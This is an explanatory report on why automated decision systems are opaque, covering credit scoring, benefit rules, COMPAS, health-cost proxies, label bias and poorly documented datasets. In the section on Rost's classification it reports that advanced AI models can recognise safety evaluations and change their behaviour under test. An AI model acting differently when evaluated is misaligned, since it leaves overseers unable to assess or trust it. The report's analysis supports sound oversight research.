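# Sources of opacity in automated decision systems, from design to use

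## What opacity means in automated decisions

An automated decision system is software, together with the people and rules around it, that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people or cases. Public agencies use such systems to work out who qualifies for benefits and to score the risk of child neglect. Companies use them to screen job applicants and to predict whether a customer will pay. Such a system is opaque to someone when a barrier keeps them from knowing or understanding something relevant about how it works. The barrier, which rarely affects everyone, may be a trade secret, a missing record, a formula too long to follow or a lack of technical training.

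### One refused application

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her finances as too weak. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person in her position can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to supply it. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that the information was a trade secret, and lost. A further dispute over how to enforce that ruling reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU's judgment, shows how little each party could see.

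CK had a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting", but she could not tell from these how the firm had arrived at its prediction. The refusal was more puzzling because her credit score was good, according to a consumer-law commentary, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

The phone company's staff would have known the result and their employer's rule for acting on it, but they depended on Dun & Bradstreet for the reasons behind the result. An engineer there could presumably look up the formula and the value CK received on each factor. But the engineer would not have known CK's actual circumstances, and might not have known the lowest score the phone company would accept.

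The bodies that had to check the firm's conduct struggled too. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had explained enough, although the firm had added nothing since losing in court. When CK challenged this, the Vienna administrative court concluded that only a specialist could say what the firm had to disclose to her, and it appointed one. The expert said the firm had to provide at least the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, CK's value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To verify this information, CK would also need other people's cases, so the expert said the firm should list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

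The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that a firm must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be more useful to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An expert may need the formula, but it might not help CK, the person in the case, understand the decision.

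### What counts as an automated decision system

The definition is deliberately broad. It includes systems in which a human makes the final decision, because a clerk who always follows a score exercises little judgment. It also includes the organisation around the software. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) treats automated decision-making as a sociotechnical process, in which the choices of the people who design and run a system matter alongside the model.

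*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts decision software by what it allows officials, citizens and auditors to do. In the simplest kind, people write the decision rules by hand. The platforms that determine eligibility for public benefits in several US states, such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, work this way. When they failed, it was usually because someone had coded a rule incorrectly or distorted the policy in turning it into code.

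Other systems derive their rules from past cases. In these systems, a model is the function that turns information about a case, such as an applicant's income and age, into an output, such as a risk score. A parameter is an adjustable number in the model, such as the weight given to income. Training sets the parameters by fitting the model to past cases. A label is the recorded answer for a past case, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", which the model is trained to predict.

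A statistical score is often a fairly simple model. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to rate families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool relies on logistic regression, a method that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Auditors can see from the weights which inputs raise a score.

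Inspecting a neural network in that way is uninformative even for experts, because its many parameters interact. Rystrøm and colleagues cite Amazon's abandoned résumé-screening tool as an example of such a system. Its developers trained it on ten years of applications, and it marked down résumés that referred to women's colleges or women's sports. An auditor could not have found the bias in any single rule, because it arose from many weak signals combined.

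Language models are neural networks that an outside company has usually trained on general text and that an organisation then adapts to its own work. The organisation gains a versatile tool but loses much of its ability to inspect the training data or process. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. MyCity gave advice and did not decide cases, but a language model becomes part of an automated decision system once an official relies, for example, on its summary of a file or its recommendation. Some governments are going further and letting such models take actions across several databases, as Estonia plans to do with its Bürokratt assistant.

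### Opaque to whom, and when

Philosophers of science met the same problem in computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008; in print 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque relative to an agent at a given time if and only if the agent does not know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements at that time.

Humphreys doesn't specify what makes an element "epistemically relevant", noting only that it depends on the kind of process. Even in a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. Zednik (2019) specifies this for machine learning in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. An element is, for example, a step in the process that turns inputs into outputs, and it is relevant to an agent who can cite it to explain another step or the final output. Different elements are relevant to different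 people because they want different things explained.

Zednik illustrates this with a bank's system for assessing loan risk. The teller who types in an application needs to know what to enter in the income, date-of-birth and address fields, and which output to pass on. The back-office employee who accepts or rejects the application relies on that output. The software engineer must find and adjust whatever lies between input and output. Examiners, such as regulators, need to determine whether the system complies with privacy and anti-discrimination law. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision concerns, and has different questions.

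A system can therefore be transparent to one person and opaque to another. The teller needs to know only a little, which the bank can supply in a short manual. The engineer has far more access but may still find the system opaque, because far more of its elements are relevant to her job. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) call opacity "perspectival" when it arises only for some users of an algorithm, and contrast it with computational complexity, which they take to affect all users equally. On Zednik's account that contrast is too sharp, because a computation that nobody can follow is an obstacle only to those who need to follow it.

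The reference to a time also matters, because CK's position would change on the day she received a proper explanation, and knowledge can go out of date. Wood and Rebera (2026) observe in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers who retrain a system every few weeks or months may replace a version before anyone has finished reviewing it.

For decisions about people, Humphreys's definition of opacity is too broad in two ways. First, a single missing element makes a process opaque, so nearly everything is opaque to nearly everyone, although he notes that readers can construct definitions of partial and full opacity. Second, it counts plain ignorance as opacity. A caseworker who has never opened a public rulebook does not know the rules, but nothing prevents her from learning them. Defining opacity as a barrier to knowledge excludes her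 case. Defining it as a barrier to understanding as well as knowledge includes CK's case, even after someone has given her the formula.

Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every relevant element. He had in mind simulations that carry out so many computations, so quickly, that no person or group could retrace them in practice. Zednik takes this impossibility to be practical, not logical. It depends on limited time, money and computing power, so better methods of analysis can reduce the opacity. Humphreys's remarks seem to fit this reading, since he accepts that a new mathematical solution to a simulation's equations would remove the opacity between model and application. Researchers disagree about whether essential opacity rules out full understanding of a deployed system.

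### The stages of a system's life

Much of what CK might have wanted to know was not in the formula. Someone had decided that a €10 contract needed a credit check, and someone had chosen the factors. The expert's list covered neither decision. People make choices like these at every stage, and each is a separate source of opacity.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines stages from the initial case for building a system to monitoring it in use. Procurement and withdrawal should also be separate stages, because organisations often buy systems that others built, and people may still need to contest a decision after the system used to make it has been withdrawn.

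| Lifecycle stage | What people decide | Who needs to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Whether to automate, what the system should achieve, and which measurable quantity (a proxy) will stand in for that aim | Leaders who approve the project; members of the public who may object to the aim |
| Data | Which records to collect, how to clean and link them, and how to label past cases | Developers; auditors who look for bias; people whose records go in |
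| Training | Which type of model to fit and how to choose among the candidates | Developers; engineers who will maintain the model |
| Evaluation | How well the system must perform, and on which cases, before anyone relies on it | Leaders who authorise its use; auditors |
| Procurement | What to buy, and what rights of inspection to write into the contract | The buyer's staff; auditors and courts that may ask for records |
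| Use | Which output leads to which action, and when staff may overrule it | Caseworkers; decision subjects |
| Updating | When to retrain or alter the system, and how to check the new version | Caseworkers used to the old version; auditors |
| Withdrawal | When to stop, which records to keep, and which past decisions to reopen | Decision subjects with a complaint; the team that builds the replacement |

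In practice, teams blend the stages or return to earlier ones, practitioners told Kim and colleagues. The researchers also tried out their review method on two systems, a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. In both cases, they found that staff turnover had left gaps in what the team knew. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one of its intended users wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it. Two systems and eleven interviews are too few to establish how common such gaps are, but they do show that people inside an organisation may not know how its system came about.

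### Three sources of opacity

At any of these stages, opacity may come from the evidence, the priorities of those in charge, or the limits of the people trying to understand the system. This report uses these three groups to organize the material that follows. They come from no single publication, and published classifications divide the sources differently. The grouping is useful mainly because the remedies differ. A court can order a firm to hand over a formula, but that won't make the formula easy to follow or show whether the data in it have much to do with paying a phone bill.

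Inscrutable evidence means data, labels or learned relations whose bearing on a decision nobody can determine by inspecting them, even with full access. It can arise without a neural network. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a hand-written rule that declines benefits to anyone with more than six continuous months of unemployment. Anyone can understand the rule, but its wording does not show whether it disadvantages women who took maternity leave, because that depends on how the rule applies to actual applicants' records.

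Misaligned priorities are aims of developers or deployers, such as profit, speed or secrecy, that compete with making a system understandable. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that an organisation controls the extent of technical opacity when it chooses its algorithm, and that opaque models often perform only a little better than explainable ones. Unless the law requires disclosure, the organisation decides this trade-off for itself. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where users are uninformed only because a more powerful party has decided to keep them so, and could justify the output if it wanted. Opacity can also be unintentional. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* describes an "unwitting" opacity that arises when the people responsible for a system do not think to record how they built and used it.

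Bounded comprehension refers to the limits that memory, time, expertise and staffing place on what people and institutions can understand. Rystrøm and colleagues note that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can exceed those limits. So can a regression with thousands of variables, even though each rule and each weight is visible. Lack of background matters as much as quantity. One intended user of the housing tool told Kim and colleagues that the review questions were so far from their usual way of thinking that they doubted they had been any help. The same person thought that people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all.

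## How the sources of opacity have been classified

Researchers have classified opacity in different ways to suit different purposes. Some sort it by cause and others by what it keeps people from knowing. A more recent scheme sorts it by whether disclosure would help. Several of these classifications build on three forms of opacity that Jenna Burrell, of the University of California, Berkeley, described in 2016.

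### Sorting by cause

Burrell wrote about machine-learning algorithms, such as spam filters and credit scores, that classify things or people. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box* (2016), a blog essay about her article, calls her three forms of opacity intentional, illiterate and intrinsic.

Intentional opacity is secrecy. Google, for example, does not disclose the details of PageRank, its method of ranking web pages, partly because rivals could copy them and partly because people could use them to manipulate the rankings. Illiterate opacity arises because most people cannot read code, so it would remain even if every company published its source code. Intrinsic opacity comes from a mismatch between how machine-learning algorithms work and how people reason. An algorithm that adjusts its rules while working through billions of examples may end up with rules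 that give useful results but nobody can interpret.

Each form needs its own remedy. The essay suggests that legislators could repeal the laws that protect secrecy, or appoint auditors to inspect algorithms on the public's behalf. Schools could teach programming, and specialist journalists could explain technical matters to the public. None of this would help with intrinsic opacity. The only remedy the essay offers for that is to design systems that do not rely on intrinsically opaque algorithms.

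In the essay, intrinsic opacity also includes messy code that large teams have patched together from older programs. That is a different problem from alien reasoning, and Lazar (2022) separates the two in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, which lists secrecy, complexity and inscrutability as the sources of opacity. Complexity means that no one person can fully understand a system, which was already true of many systems before machine learning. Inscrutability is a further problem with learned models, which relate so many variables in such irregular ways that people struggle to make sense of the patterns. For example, a score might rise with income up to a point and then suddenly drop.

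Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, found the existing lists of sources incomplete. They combined the lists and added a lack of tools, a lack of resources and lost knowledge as sources, which gave them eight sources in three groups. Architectural sources come from the structure of the system, analytical sources from what people lack when they try to analyse it, and socio-technical sources from the way people and organisations build and use it.

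| Group | Source | What stands in the way | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | The system has too many elements, or they interact in complicated ways | Simplify the system; give an explanation that picks out the relevant part |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | The system holds information in a form, or with a content, that people do not recognise | Translate it into human concepts with explanation methods; choose a readable model from the start |
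| Analytical | Missing skills and background knowledge | The reader lacks the training to follow the system | Education; explanations that suit the audience; deferring to experts |
| Analytical | Missing tools | The software needed to analyse the system does not exist or is unavailable | Explanation methods; visualisation; searchable databases |
| Analytical | Lacking resources | The analysis would take too much computing power, time or money | More resources; a model or analysis that needs fewer |
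| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | People rely on colleagues' work that they lack the expertise to assess | Collaboration between experts; trustworthy institutions |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | Nobody still understands an old program or its language | Documentation and training beforehand; reverse engineering or replacement afterwards |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | An organisation keeps the system's workings hidden | Legislation; reverse engineering; open-source software; whistle-blowing |

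Foreign representation is the least familiar of these. A neural network stores what it has learned as patterns spread across many numbers. Researchers can sometimes match a pattern to a human concept, such as "tree", but networks also respond to subtle patterns that mean nothing to people. For those, Mann and colleagues suggest inventing new concepts, or accepting an approximation if no translation works.

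Mann and colleagues are less hopeful about epistemic dependence. Programmers routinely use libraries, which are ready-made code that other people wrote, without inspecting them. A programmer could in principle learn enough to check everything, but hardly anyone has the time, so Mann and colleagues think people may have to accept this source of opacity as "a necessary evil".

### Sorting by what people do not know

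The cause of opacity does not settle what it keeps people from knowing. In 2022, Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, proposed a classification that starts from people's purposes. (By contrast, *Deep opacity and AI* sorts by who cannot know, and reserves "deep opacity" for what even experts could never find out.)

Facchini and Termine object to the common assumption that neural networks are opaque by nature while formulas and rulebooks are transparent. Wood and Rebera come close to that assumption when they describe any system built on a neural network as opaque in practice and in principle. Facchini and Termine give counterexamples from science. Some researchers who study human vision regard neural networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something that works like a brain could produce sight. A molecular biologist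 who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a neural network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, because neither describes the mechanism.

One classification distinguishes access, link and semantic opacity. Access opacity means people cannot find out how a system is built and how it works. It can affect the training procedure, the finished model or the training data. The data may be secret, or too large and varied to check. Developers may have converted the data into a numerical format that nobody can read or turn back into the original records. If a system learned from an open environment such as the web, it is practically impossible to work out afterwards which data influenced it.

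Facchini and Termine attribute access opacity to the designers' policies on transparency, the background knowledge of the people trying to understand the system, and the system's complexity. They relate these causes to Burrell's three forms of opacity, so on their account she had described the causes of only one kind.

Link opacity means that people can learn too little from a model about the part of the world it is supposed to represent. A model fitted to past cases shows which things tend to occur together, but not what causes what. Facchini and Termine use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three questions: "what if I see x?", "what if I do x?" and "what if I had done x?" Observed data are enough to answer the first, but the other two also require assumptions about causes.

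Facchini and Termine had scientific research in mind, but the gap exists in credit scoring too. Dun & Bradstreet could have told CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, how her score would have changed with different data. That would have described how the formula behaves, but no one could tell from the formula alone whether a person whose circumstances changed in the same way would become more likely to pay her bills.

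Semantic opacity means that people cannot say what the contents of a model, or the steps of its calculation, stand for. A written rule that refuses applicants below a certain income has a plain meaning, but a parameter in a neural network is given its value because that value reduces prediction errors, and it may have no other meaning. The three forms can occur separately, but one can cause another. For instance, scientists who cannot interpret a model's contents will struggle to learn about the world from them.

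Mittelstadt and colleagues had a broader aim in 2016, when they listed six ethical concerns about algorithms, including "inscrutable evidence" and unfair outcomes. The list also includes inconclusive evidence (correlations that leave the conclusion uncertain) and misguided evidence (poor data that produce poor results). Neither of these two is a form of opacity, since anyone might be able to see, for example, that the data are poor.

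The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* uses the same categories. It describes evidence as inscrutable when people cannot follow or examine its connection to the conclusion, either because they have no access to the dataset or because they cannot trace how its many features contributed to the result. Disclosure would solve only the first problem, so it makes sense to treat a withheld dataset as a matter of priorities and keep "inscrutable evidence" for the second.

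The broader category is adequate when the task is only to sort. *Mapping the public debate on ethical concerns* used the list to categorise a year of articles in leading UK national newspapers. The difference between data a company hid and data nobody could interpret hardly matters for that purpose, though it is very important to someone who has to fix the system.

### Sorting by whether disclosure helps

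Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the voluntary safety policies of AI companies. Rost used the comparison to classify opacity into six forms and judged for each whether disclosure would restore oversight.

Disclosure works for proprietary opacity, where an organisation withholds information that an overseer could understand. It helps only partly with complexity opacity, where there is too much to review. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its staff can review each one, but reviewing them all strains their capacity, and whatever they don't prioritise goes unreviewed.

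Regulatory opacity arises in the steps between a law and its application. The EU's AI Act contains requirements such as "fairness", which standards bodies turn into technical specifications without the democratic debate that produced the law. Opening up the standards process would partly reduce this opacity.

The remaining forms are difficult to remedy through disclosure. Rost illustrates epistemic opacity by comparing AI with nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but testers of an AI model can show only that it has a dangerous capability, never that it lacks one. Adversarial opacity occurs when a system detects that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour. Rost cites evidence that the most advanced AI models recognise safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. In self-referential opacity, an organisation writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets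 the results, so there is no outside overseer to receive a disclosure.

Rost places the main boundary before adversarial opacity, arguing that a system or organisation beyond that point can respond to disclosure in ways that defeat it. But that boundary does not quite match the verdicts, because disclosure also fails for epistemic opacity. The evidence is also thin. One analyst rated all six cases using his own framework. The most capable AI systems in the sample also had some of the weakest institutions overseeing them, so either capability or weak oversight could explain the pattern. Rost acknowledges this and offers the scheme as a hypothesis.

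The later forms of opacity matter little for most credit scores and benefit rules, because a fixed formula behaves the same whether or not it is being audited. This is less certain if an agency uses an advanced language model for the same work.

### Where the categories fit badly

Lazar's classification comes closest to dividing the sources of opacity into inscrutable evidence, misaligned priorities and bounded comprehension. The others sometimes group the sources differently.

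| Classification | Inscrutable evidence | Misaligned priorities | Bounded comprehension | No clear place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Mismatch between machine and human reasoning | Secrecy | Technical illiteracy | |
| Mittelstadt and colleagues | Inscrutable evidence, if people have the data but cannot trace their effect | Inscrutable evidence, if someone withholds the data | | The other five concerns, which are mostly not about opacity |
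| Lazar | Inscrutability | Secrecy | Complexity | |
| Facchini and Termine | Link opacity; semantic opacity; access opacity from unreadable data formats | Access opacity from designers' policies | Access opacity from complexity or lack of background knowledge | |
| Mann and colleagues | Foreign representation; complexity, in part | Intentional concealment; lost knowledge, in part | Missing skills; missing tools; lacking resources; epistemic dependence; complexity, in part; lost knowledge, in part | |
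| Rost | Epistemic | Proprietary; self-referential | Complexity | Regulatory; adversarial |

Complexity is the hardest source of opacity to classify. Mann and colleagues treat it as a property of the system, but they concede that it could equally be a limit of the human mind. Rost attributes it to the institution doing the reviewing.

One way to distinguish bounded comprehension from inscrutable evidence is to imagine a reader with unlimited time and help. If she could follow the system, as she eventually could with thousands of intersecting benefit rules, the obstacle was bounded comprehension. She could also do all of a neural network's arithmetic by hand, but she might still not know what the intermediate values represent. The part that remains unclear is inscrutable evidence. Many systems have both problems, and shortening a model may solve only one of them.

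Lost knowledge belongs in two categories, one for the present problem and one for its cause. Many businesses still run programs in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s. The last generation of COBOL programmers is retiring, and most universities stopped teaching the language decades ago. A company that cannot maintain its old code today faces a limit of comprehension, and it can only reverse-engineer the code or replace it. But managers could have prevented the problem by paying for documentation and training while the experts were still there. They may have put other priorities first without intending any secrecy, so the loss may also be a case of "unwitting" opacity.

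The same piece of code can fall into several categories, depending on when it is classified. Mann and colleagues discuss kludges, makeshift solutions to a programming problem. A kludge makes a program more complex as soon as someone adds it. Coworkers who build on it without understanding it depend on its author, and the knowledge may be lost when the author leaves.

Rost's adversarial opacity fits the three sources poorly. The model's behaviour under test is misleading evidence because the model is responding to the test, and a more open developer or a better-trained examiner would not necessarily remove the problem. Regulatory opacity concerns the rules that govern a system more than the system itself. None of the classifications has a separate category for update opacity, which arises when people do not know how or why an update changed a system's behaviour.

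### From source to remedy

Mann and colleagues argue that the best remedy for opacity depends on its source, and they propose two questions for finding the source. The first is whether someone is intentionally concealing the system. The second is whether the system is opaque to the relevant experts. If it is opaque only to laypeople, they probably lack the skills, knowledge or tools to understand it. If it is opaque to experts too, the remaining possible sources include complexity, foreign representation and epistemic dependence.

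COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a statistical model that relies on criminal history and demographic data. Its developer, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), treats the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, although it could not verify how the program worked. The court required written warnings about the program's limitations and ruled that a score must not determine a sentence.

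The answer to the first question is therefore yes, which points to legislation or reverse engineering. Mann and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS as an example of reverse engineering. ProPublica found that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. This exposed an important effect of the formula, but a defendant still could not see how the program had reached her score.

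Outsiders cannot be sure of the answer to the second question while the method is secret. Rost argues, however, that anyone with statistical training could assess COMPAS if they had access to it. If so, disclosure would make it clear to experts, but the defendant would still lack the training to understand it. She would need an explanation in plain terms, or an expert to examine the formula for her. Asking both questions therefore shows that disclosure is necessary but would not be enough.

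The questions would be less useful if Equivant replaced the model with a neural network. The answer to the second question would become yes, leaving at least three possible sources of opacity and no further question to distinguish them, even though their remedies differ. A smaller model might solve a problem of complexity, whereas foreign representation calls for translation into human concepts, and epistemic dependence calls for experts who can pool what they know.

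The questions also miss that an expert might understand every weight in the existing version of COMPAS without knowing whether the data can predict much about a person's future conduct. Facchini and Termine would call this link opacity. Mann and colleagues mention link opacity but do not list it separately, because they think it results from complexity combined with foreign representation. The COMPAS example suggests otherwise, since its formula is fairly simple and its inputs are familiar.

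Sources and remedies are less closely linked than their argument suggests. They recommend some form of explanation method for at least four of their eight sources. A single source can also require different remedies. A simpler model would help someone struggling with one complicated program but would do little for a regulator with more than 1,250 devices to review. Burrell drew a more modest conclusion. In a passage quoted in DataEthics' *How the machine ‘thinks’*, she wrote that solving the problem "will not be accomplished by a single tool or process" and that the right combination of audits, education and more transparent alternatives depends on the application.

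Mann and colleagues present their classification as a starting point. As of 2023, they had not validated their suggestions with practitioners, and they said researchers still needed to study how the sources interact and overlap. They also wanted versions of the questions for particular groups. Such versions would be useful for COMPAS, because a defendant, an appeal judge and an engineer at Equivant would each answer the questions differently.

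## Data, labels and targets that cannot be read

Evidence can become impossible to interpret before anyone trains a model, when developers choose what to predict, label past cases and combine records that different offices kept for different purposes. The finished dataset may contain no sign of how they did this.

### Choosing a proxy

Developers often cannot predict the thing an organisation cares about, because nobody has recorded it, so they predict a proxy. Many US hospitals, for example, offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need this most. Insurance records include costs but no measure of need. Cost is "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has", the health policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk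 Algorithm*.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested how well one of these algorithms identified the sickest patients. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, as well as the patients' medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs in the next year, without information on race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

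The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' attitudes all reduce the care they receive. An algorithm that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

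The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The exact figure depends on measuring health by the number of chronic conditions, which is itself a proxy, but tests for diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

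To isolate the effect of the target, the team trained new models in the same way but on different targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year, the share was 26.7%. Doctors' judgement did little to make up for a poor target. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

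Finding this problem required using separate health records to check how cost related to illness in each group. Nobody could have found it by reading the formula. An examiner who only compared the predictions with actual costs would have passed the algorithm, and cost was the standard target across the industry.

Later researchers have tried to work out when a proxy is safe to use. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) proposed criteria for using a causal diagram to detect label bias, a systematic gap between a proxy and what it stands for. They tested the criteria on simulations and synthetic health insurance data. An analyst has to know something about how the costs arose to draw such a diagram, and cannot learn this from the cost column. Adding inputs to the model is not a reliable fix, because an input can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the real target worse.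 For example, distance from a hospital might help predict low costs because people who live far away get less treatment than they need.

### Making labels

The label "fraud" has a less definite meaning than a cost, because whether a record contains it depends partly on whether anyone investigated. Suppose that two districts each have 10,000 benefit claimants, 2% of whom commit fraud. Investigators check a random 20% of claimants in the first district and 5% in the second, and they never miss a fraud. On average, the results would be as follows.

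| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual frauds | 200 | 200 |
| Claimants investigated | 2,000 | 500 |
| Frauds on record | 40 | 10 |
| Frauds missing from the record | 160 | 190 |

Someone who saw only the fraud column might conclude that fraud was four times as common in the first district. A model trained on that column would give claimants there higher risk scores, and if the agency therefore investigated them more, the next set of records would seem to confirm the scores.

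The expected number of recorded frauds is the number of claimants multiplied by the fraud rate and the investigation rate. In the first district, that is 10,000 × 2% × 20%, or 40. But a district of the same size that investigated everyone and had a fraud rate of 0.4% would also record 40. An analyst cannot tell the two districts apart from the fraud column alone.

A second column that marked whom each district had investigated would solve the problem, because it would show that both found fraud in 2% of the people they checked (40 out of 2,000 and 10 out of 500). This works only because the districts chose people at random. If investigators had followed tip-offs, the fraud rate among the people they checked would be a poor guide to the rate among everyone else. The second column would also show which claimants are labelled "no fraud" only because nobody checked them, as is the case for 9,500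 people in the second district.

*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about artificial speech used to train models. If nobody kept the link between a training item and its source, two different histories can leave identical records, and no later analysis of those records can distinguish the histories.

Labels can also come from other models. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined a widely used set of test questions for medical AI, for which language models had generated some of the reference answers. A substantial fraction of the answers were clinically unsound. The researchers showed experimentally that such errors can materially affect both a language model's training and the assessment of its performance. They proposed a review procedure that makes efficient use of physicians' feedback,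 so the remedy still depends on people who can judge the answers independently.

### Merging records and adding more

Now suppose the benefits agency merges the two districts' files and drops the column that identifies the district. Suppose also that 60% of claimants in the first district rent their homes, compared with 20% in the second, and that renters are no more likely than anyone else to commit fraud. The merged file would contain 26 recorded frauds among 8,000 renters and 24 among 12,000 other claimants. The recorded rate would be about 0.33% for renters and 0.20% for the rest, so a model could learn that renting is a sign of fraud, when renters were only more likely to live where the agency investigated more people.

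Both districts' columns had the same name and format, so merging them would not produce an error message. Other mismatches can be just as hard to see afterwards. One office may have recorded income before tax and another after tax, or a clerk may have joined the files of two people with the same name.

Collecting more cases would not correct the fraud records. Even with a million claimants in each district, the recorded rates would differ by a factor of four, and an analyst would become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

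A larger dataset is also harder to inspect. At one minute per record, one person would need about 90 working years to read 10 million records. Software can search for duplicates or impossible values, but someone has to think of each check first. Size alone is a problem of bounded comprehension, but even with unlimited time, a reader could not recover an investigation rate that nobody recorded.

### What a dataset might reveal

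The philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in *Deep opacity in AI*. In shallow opacity, an organisation could explain an output but does not. In standard opacity, which Müller attributes to machine learning, the experts themselves cannot explain the output. Deep opacity concerns what information the data contain, and even experts with full access and the best available methods cannot remove this opacity.

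Müller argues that analysts can know only what a particular method reveals about a particular dataset, not what a future method might find or what combining the data with another dataset might show. He gives the example of monitoring data from premature babies. Hospitals used to discard almost all of these data after using them for alarms and routine records. When researchers analysed the data, they found patterns that hospital staff had not known about, which gave warning of life-threatening conditions before any symptoms appeared.

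The same thing can happen with information that people want to keep private. Organisations have released databases they believed were anonymous, and others have then worked out whom the records described. A single rare characteristic may be enough to identify someone. Müller concludes that nobody can guarantee that such data are anonymous, and that people cannot give informed consent to uses whose main implications nobody can know. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency that deleted ethnicity from its files could not guarantee that nobody would be able to infer it from the remaining columns.

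Unexpected information in the data can also cause a model to make errors that are hard to anticipate. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes how a neural network might classify medical images as showing cancer by relying on non-medical information included in the images by mistake.

Müller's argument is convincing for open-ended questions, such as what anyone could ever learn from a dataset. But experts can still answer narrower ones, such as whether last year's scores were higher for women than for men. He also describes differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about an individual. In one version, a random half of survey respondents answer truthfully and the other half answer yes or no at random. If 30% of all respondents say yes, about 25 percentage points come from the random answers.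 The remaining 5 points come from the truthful half, so the true rate is about 10%.

This protects people because no single answer is reliable. For the same reason, an agency could use such data to study claimants as a group but not to decide whether a particular person qualifies for a benefit.

### Data of unknown origin

Sometimes developers do not know where their data came from. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) checked a stroke dataset and a diabetes dataset against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models. Both came from Kaggle, a website where users share data. The datasets met none of the nine items, according to the Queensland University of Technology (2026), where Gibson is a doctoral student. Neither included any information on when, where, why or how anyone had collected the data.

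Even so, Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had used the datasets to build prediction models, and evidence that three of the models had been used clinically. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reported that a further 11 were built into computer or phone tools and that two stroke calculators were still online.

Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) describes warning signs in the data. The files contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, which is unusual for real patients. Papers that used the stroke data gave conflicting accounts of where the data came from, including clinics in Bangladesh and the electronic health records of the consulting firm McKinsey. One author defended his use of a dataset by citing 25 other articles that had used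 it. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that relied on the two datasets.

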